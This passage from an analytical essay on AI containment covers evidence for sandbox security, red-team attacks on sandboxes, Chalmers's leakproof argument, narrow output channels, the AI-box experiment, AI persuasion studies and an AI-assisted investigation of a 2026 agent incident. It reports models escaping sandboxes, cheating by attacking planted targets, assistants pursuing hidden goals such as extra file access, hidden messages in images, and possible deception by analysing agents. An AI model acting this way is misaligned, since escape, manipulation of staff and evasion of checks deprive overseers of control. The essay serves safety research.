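Several things can make *q* small. In the fifty-flaw example, the model searched and usually found nothing, but a highly skilled model may not search at all. It may have no motive to leave, either of its own or from its tasks, or it may suspect a test and wait. Developers may also fail to notice or understand an escape, as happened with the early signs at OpenAI. If an able model would escape with probability 0.9 but the developers would miss half of all escapes, *q* is only 0.45, and a month with no observed escape leaves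 the chance that the model is able to escape at about 19%.

The better behaved a model is, the less a record without escapes reveals about whether the sandbox can contain it. After the July incident, OpenAI put tempting targets next to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, where attacking them would be cheating. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. This is good news about Astra's motives, but it makes a month without an escape by Astra weaker evidence that a sandbox is secure than a month without one by Sol, even though Astra is the better hacker. If a later version were equally skilled but had worse motives, the developers could not rely on Astra's record.

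Developers also have less reason for reassurance after the AI becomes more capable. Suppose they have lowered their estimate of the chance that it can escape to 4%, and then train a new version that has a 20% chance of being able to escape if the old one could not. Their estimate rises to about 23%, close to where it started.

### Attacking the barrier instead of waiting

Developers can have people and other models attack the sandbox on purpose instead of waiting for a model to reveal a weakness. Because these attackers have been told to escape, developers know they are trying, which removes the largest source of doubt.

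Suppose a team of attackers has a 50% chance of finding a way out that the model could use, if one exists. If five teams attack independently and all fail, the chance that the model could escape falls from 30% to about 1.3%. Five quiet months with *q* at 0.1 would lower it only to about 20%. Repeated failures by independent attackers are therefore much stronger evidence that the model can't escape than quiet months are, even if each attack could easily miss a way out.

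Developers can also check how good their attackers are. They could put known weaknesses into a copy of the sandbox, as Marchand and colleagues did, and count how many the attackers find. A team that finds half of them has roughly the 50% chance in the example, at least for weaknesses of that kind. Attackers also do better if developers tell them more. When Marchand and colleagues revealed what type of weakness was present, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. A team that knows the sandbox's design can therefore partly make up for being less able than the model inside.

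The calculation depends heavily on the teams' attempts being independent. If half of the ways out that the model might use were of a kind that none of the five teams would ever think of, their failures would leave the chance at about 18%, and another fifty similar teams would hardly lower it further. Using different kinds of attackers helps, because one may find what another misses. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 solved tasks in common, but only Mythos Preview solved another 56 and only GPT-5.5 solved another 26.

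OpenAI has begun to use its own models to attack its research environments continuously. This makes repeated attacks practical, but developers still need an attacker as capable as the model in the sandbox, and often the only one available is that model itself. It can attack its own sandbox if a second sandbox surrounds the first, as in Marchand and colleagues' test, but its failure to escape is good evidence that the sandbox can contain it only if it was really trying.

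Developers also need to repeat the attacks whenever they change the sandbox or put a more capable model in it. OpenAI's staff attacked their own environments in August, and in September a model still found a gap that a configuration error had left.

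## Whether the people around the AI are part of what contains it

OpenAI's agents kept control of the package service for about a week in the summer of 2026, partly because the people on call saw no need to stop the tests. No model had persuaded them of this. OpenAI's barrier was faulty, but a sound one would also depend on people, because they read the AI's output, decide what to use and can change the rules. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the container supplies the mechanism, while the developers have to choose the policy on who may communicate with the AI and how.

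### Chalmers's leakproof system

The philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest arrangement he could think of. Developers would create the AI inside a virtual world, where nothing it did could have a direct effect outside. They would watch how it behaved there and then decide whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system of this kind is impossible, or at least pointless. The argument goes roughly like this:

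1. An AI that nobody can observe is of no use or interest to anyone.
2. Once people observe it, information passes from its world into theirs and affects them.
3. Those people can give the AI more access, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so.
4. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could behave in whatever way would make them choose to let it out.

Knowing something about the people watching would be enough for the AI to influence them, even without a conversation. Chalmers therefore thought that developers would have to stop information leaking in as well as out, by never talking to the AI, giving it no human texts, and removing any hint that somebody had designed its world. Developers of current models do the opposite, pre-training them on an enormous amount of human writing.

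Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. He was more hopeful about earlier, less capable systems, and recommended keeping them in virtual worlds, which he considered safer than giving them bodies. His position is therefore close to the view that containment is a temporary safeguard.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that information gets out, not that the AI does. A developer who learns a single number from a sandbox is very unlikely to be persuaded by it to open the sandbox. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is a prediction about how well a superintelligence could steer people. Chalmers gives reasons to find it plausible but no way to estimate how much output such a system would need to do so.

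### How much value a narrow channel can keep

If Chalmers is right, developers have to give up some of an AI's usefulness to isolate it. The usual reply is that this can be worthwhile, because some narrow, easily checked outputs are still valuable.

Mathematical proofs are the best example. Suppose developers ask an AI to prove that a program cannot crash. They send the proof straight to a separate machine that checks every step, and people see only whether the proof is valid. That is one bit of information, but it could be very useful to whoever runs the program. Similarly, the results of a thousand pass-or-fail tests contain 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, and the developers decide in advance what each bit means. This leaves the AI very little room to make an argument.

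The channel still needs care. Babcock and colleagues warned that a capable AI might hide a message in an image, or use the image file to attack the software that opens it. A flawed proof checker would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

The reply is much less convincing when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence's invention to a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick whoever examines it. People could test whether the machine did what they wanted but could hardly establish that it did nothing else. Restricting an AI to narrow outputs therefore works better for proofs and scores than for new medicines or machines, which are a large part of what companies want from very capable AI.

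Narrow outputs also make it harder to find out what an AI is trying to do, which is one of the main reasons for containing it during development. A score shows whether a model finished its task, but to learn why it behaved as it did, researchers usually have to read its reasoning, often at great length. Babcock and colleagues suggested that developers stop holding two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and handle even its log files and metrics with great care above a higher level. Developers who followed this advice would learn less about the motives of more intelligent systems, even though those systems worry them more.

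### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to test the claim that someone who has firmly decided to keep an AI contained cannot be talked out of it. In his experiment, one person plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper does not release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20.

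He wrote down fuller rules after the second game. The AI player may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by refusing. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

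An entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gives the best-known results. Yudkowsky played five games and Justin Corwin played 26, and both persuaded the gatekeeper to let the AI out "on many - but not all - occasions". Later volunteers have reported both outcomes. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of letting the AI out. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

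Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts of his games. Under his rules, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He argues that people who knew how a gatekeeper had given in would say it would never have worked on them. This is a reasonable worry about hindsight, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what happened. A gatekeeper might, for example, have agreed to lose to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and that result would not be evidence of what would happen in a real laboratory.

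The games are some evidence that a person can sincerely expect to hold out, and have a small financial reason to do so, and still give in to a human within a few hours. We can't estimate from them how often this would happen, because the players chose to take part and Yudkowsky played only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Five games would be too few even with a random sample of players, since three wins in five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true success rate. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

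It is also unclear whether a real gatekeeper would do better or worse. A real AI could be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky and could keep trying for months. But a real gatekeeper could end the conversation, think about it overnight and ask colleagues, which Yudkowsky's rules don't allow, and would have much more than $20 at stake. The game also counts only voluntary releases, so it leaves out what may be the more likely failure, someone letting an AI out without realizing it.

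### What controlled experiments have measured

Researchers have since measured AI's persuasiveness in studies with thousands of participants and published methods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, had online participants in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts in agreement below are relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

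| Persuader | Average shift in attitude, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is one of the study's most useful results for containment, because developers can limit the length and speed of messages with ordinary software. Such a limit would not make the AI harmless, since the restricted version was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters.

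In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. Among the people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but not about containment, because a gatekeeper can act before the effect fades.

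*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure detected a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

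The covert approach failed partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the participants. Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who did receive the arguments moved only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, possibly because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

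### Trained staff with a fixed rule

Neither study tested people whose job was to refuse. Participants who changed their minds about housing policy or gave away 50 pence lost almost nothing and broke no rule. Staff with a fixed rule can find an argument convincing and still refuse to act on it, because the rule applies whether or not they are convinced. The results therefore probably overstate how easily an AI could persuade trained staff to do something that would obviously release it.

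Staff would also know that the AI might be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants beforehand that a chatbot can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning cut the chatbot's effect on people's views by about 48%. Longer training might do better, but about half the effect remained, and it made no significant difference when the warning also said which side the AI would argue for.

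The covert result is a poor guide to sandboxed agents for a different reason. A chatbot helping someone plan a trip rarely has a natural reason to bring up basic income, but an agent in a sandbox has many reasons to bring up its own restrictions, since it may need a file it cannot reach or a package that won't install. Asking for more access is then an ordinary and often legitimate part of its work.

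In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four decisions each, including one like this. In two of the four, the person's AI assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting more access to their files than it needed. The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time with people who had no other help, and 30.4% of the time with people who also had a second, weaker AI that privately warned them about signs of manipulation. The participants had no special training and their decisions had no real consequences, but the experiment still resembles a laboratory's daily decisions more closely than a debate about politics does.

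Persuasion may also work differently in a laboratory for reasons nobody has measured. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India and found that an AI's influence varied with the topic and the country. It also found that models that used manipulative tactics more often were not consistently more successful. Counting suspicious phrases in a model's messages would therefore be a poor way to judge whether it was influencing staff.

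Professional testers can form mistaken beliefs about a system by talking to it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with the model, Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a goal. This one unusual case is little evidence of how often testers are misled.

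Even a small chance of failure matters if a laboratory has many staff who have many conversations with the AI. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of talking someone into breaking a rule each time it tries. After 200 independent attempts, the chance that it has succeeded at least once is about 87%. If two people must approve each exception and they decide independently, the chance falls to about 2%. But the second person might hear the same argument or trust the first. If the second approves half of what the first approves, the chance is about 63%. Requiring two approvals therefore helps much more if the second person doesn't talk to the AI and doesn't know what the first decided.

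A fixed rule also has to cover the decisions that laboratory staff actually make, such as whether to restart a test, copy a script to another machine, or add a server to a list of permitted addresses. Few of them will ever be asked outright whether to release the AI, but each of these smaller decisions can open a barrier, and a tired engineer may approve one without any persuasion. Somebody also has to be able to change the rules when they get in the way of legitimate work, and that person is as much a part of the container as the gatekeeper.

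### Relying on AI to understand what an AI did

If people depend on AI to understand what is happening, an AI can influence their decisions without talking to them about its own release. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far.

The three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. According to METR, the investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of other agents, to find patterns and pick a few passages for people to read. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. Axios reported that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, half-jokingly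 called the result a "slop-vestigation".

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents in the incident and those used for the analysis had this model in common, but METR does not report that any agent running in July later worked on the analysis. Axios nevertheless describes the analysis as relying on an agent that had taken part in the incident.

The investigators could not rule out deception, and they also found ordinary mistakes in the agents' analysis, some of which they had missed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators worried that this had made the July agents seem better intentioned or more impressive than they were. Such a bias could mislead developers about a model's motives even if the AI analyzing the records did not intend to deceive anyone.

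Investigators could reduce this dependence by giving the same records to models from different companies, or by planting known incidents in the records and counting how many the analysis finds. They could also have people read a random sample in full, so that an AI doesn't choose everything they see. Even with these checks, people couldn't read the whole record by hand. METR's investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.
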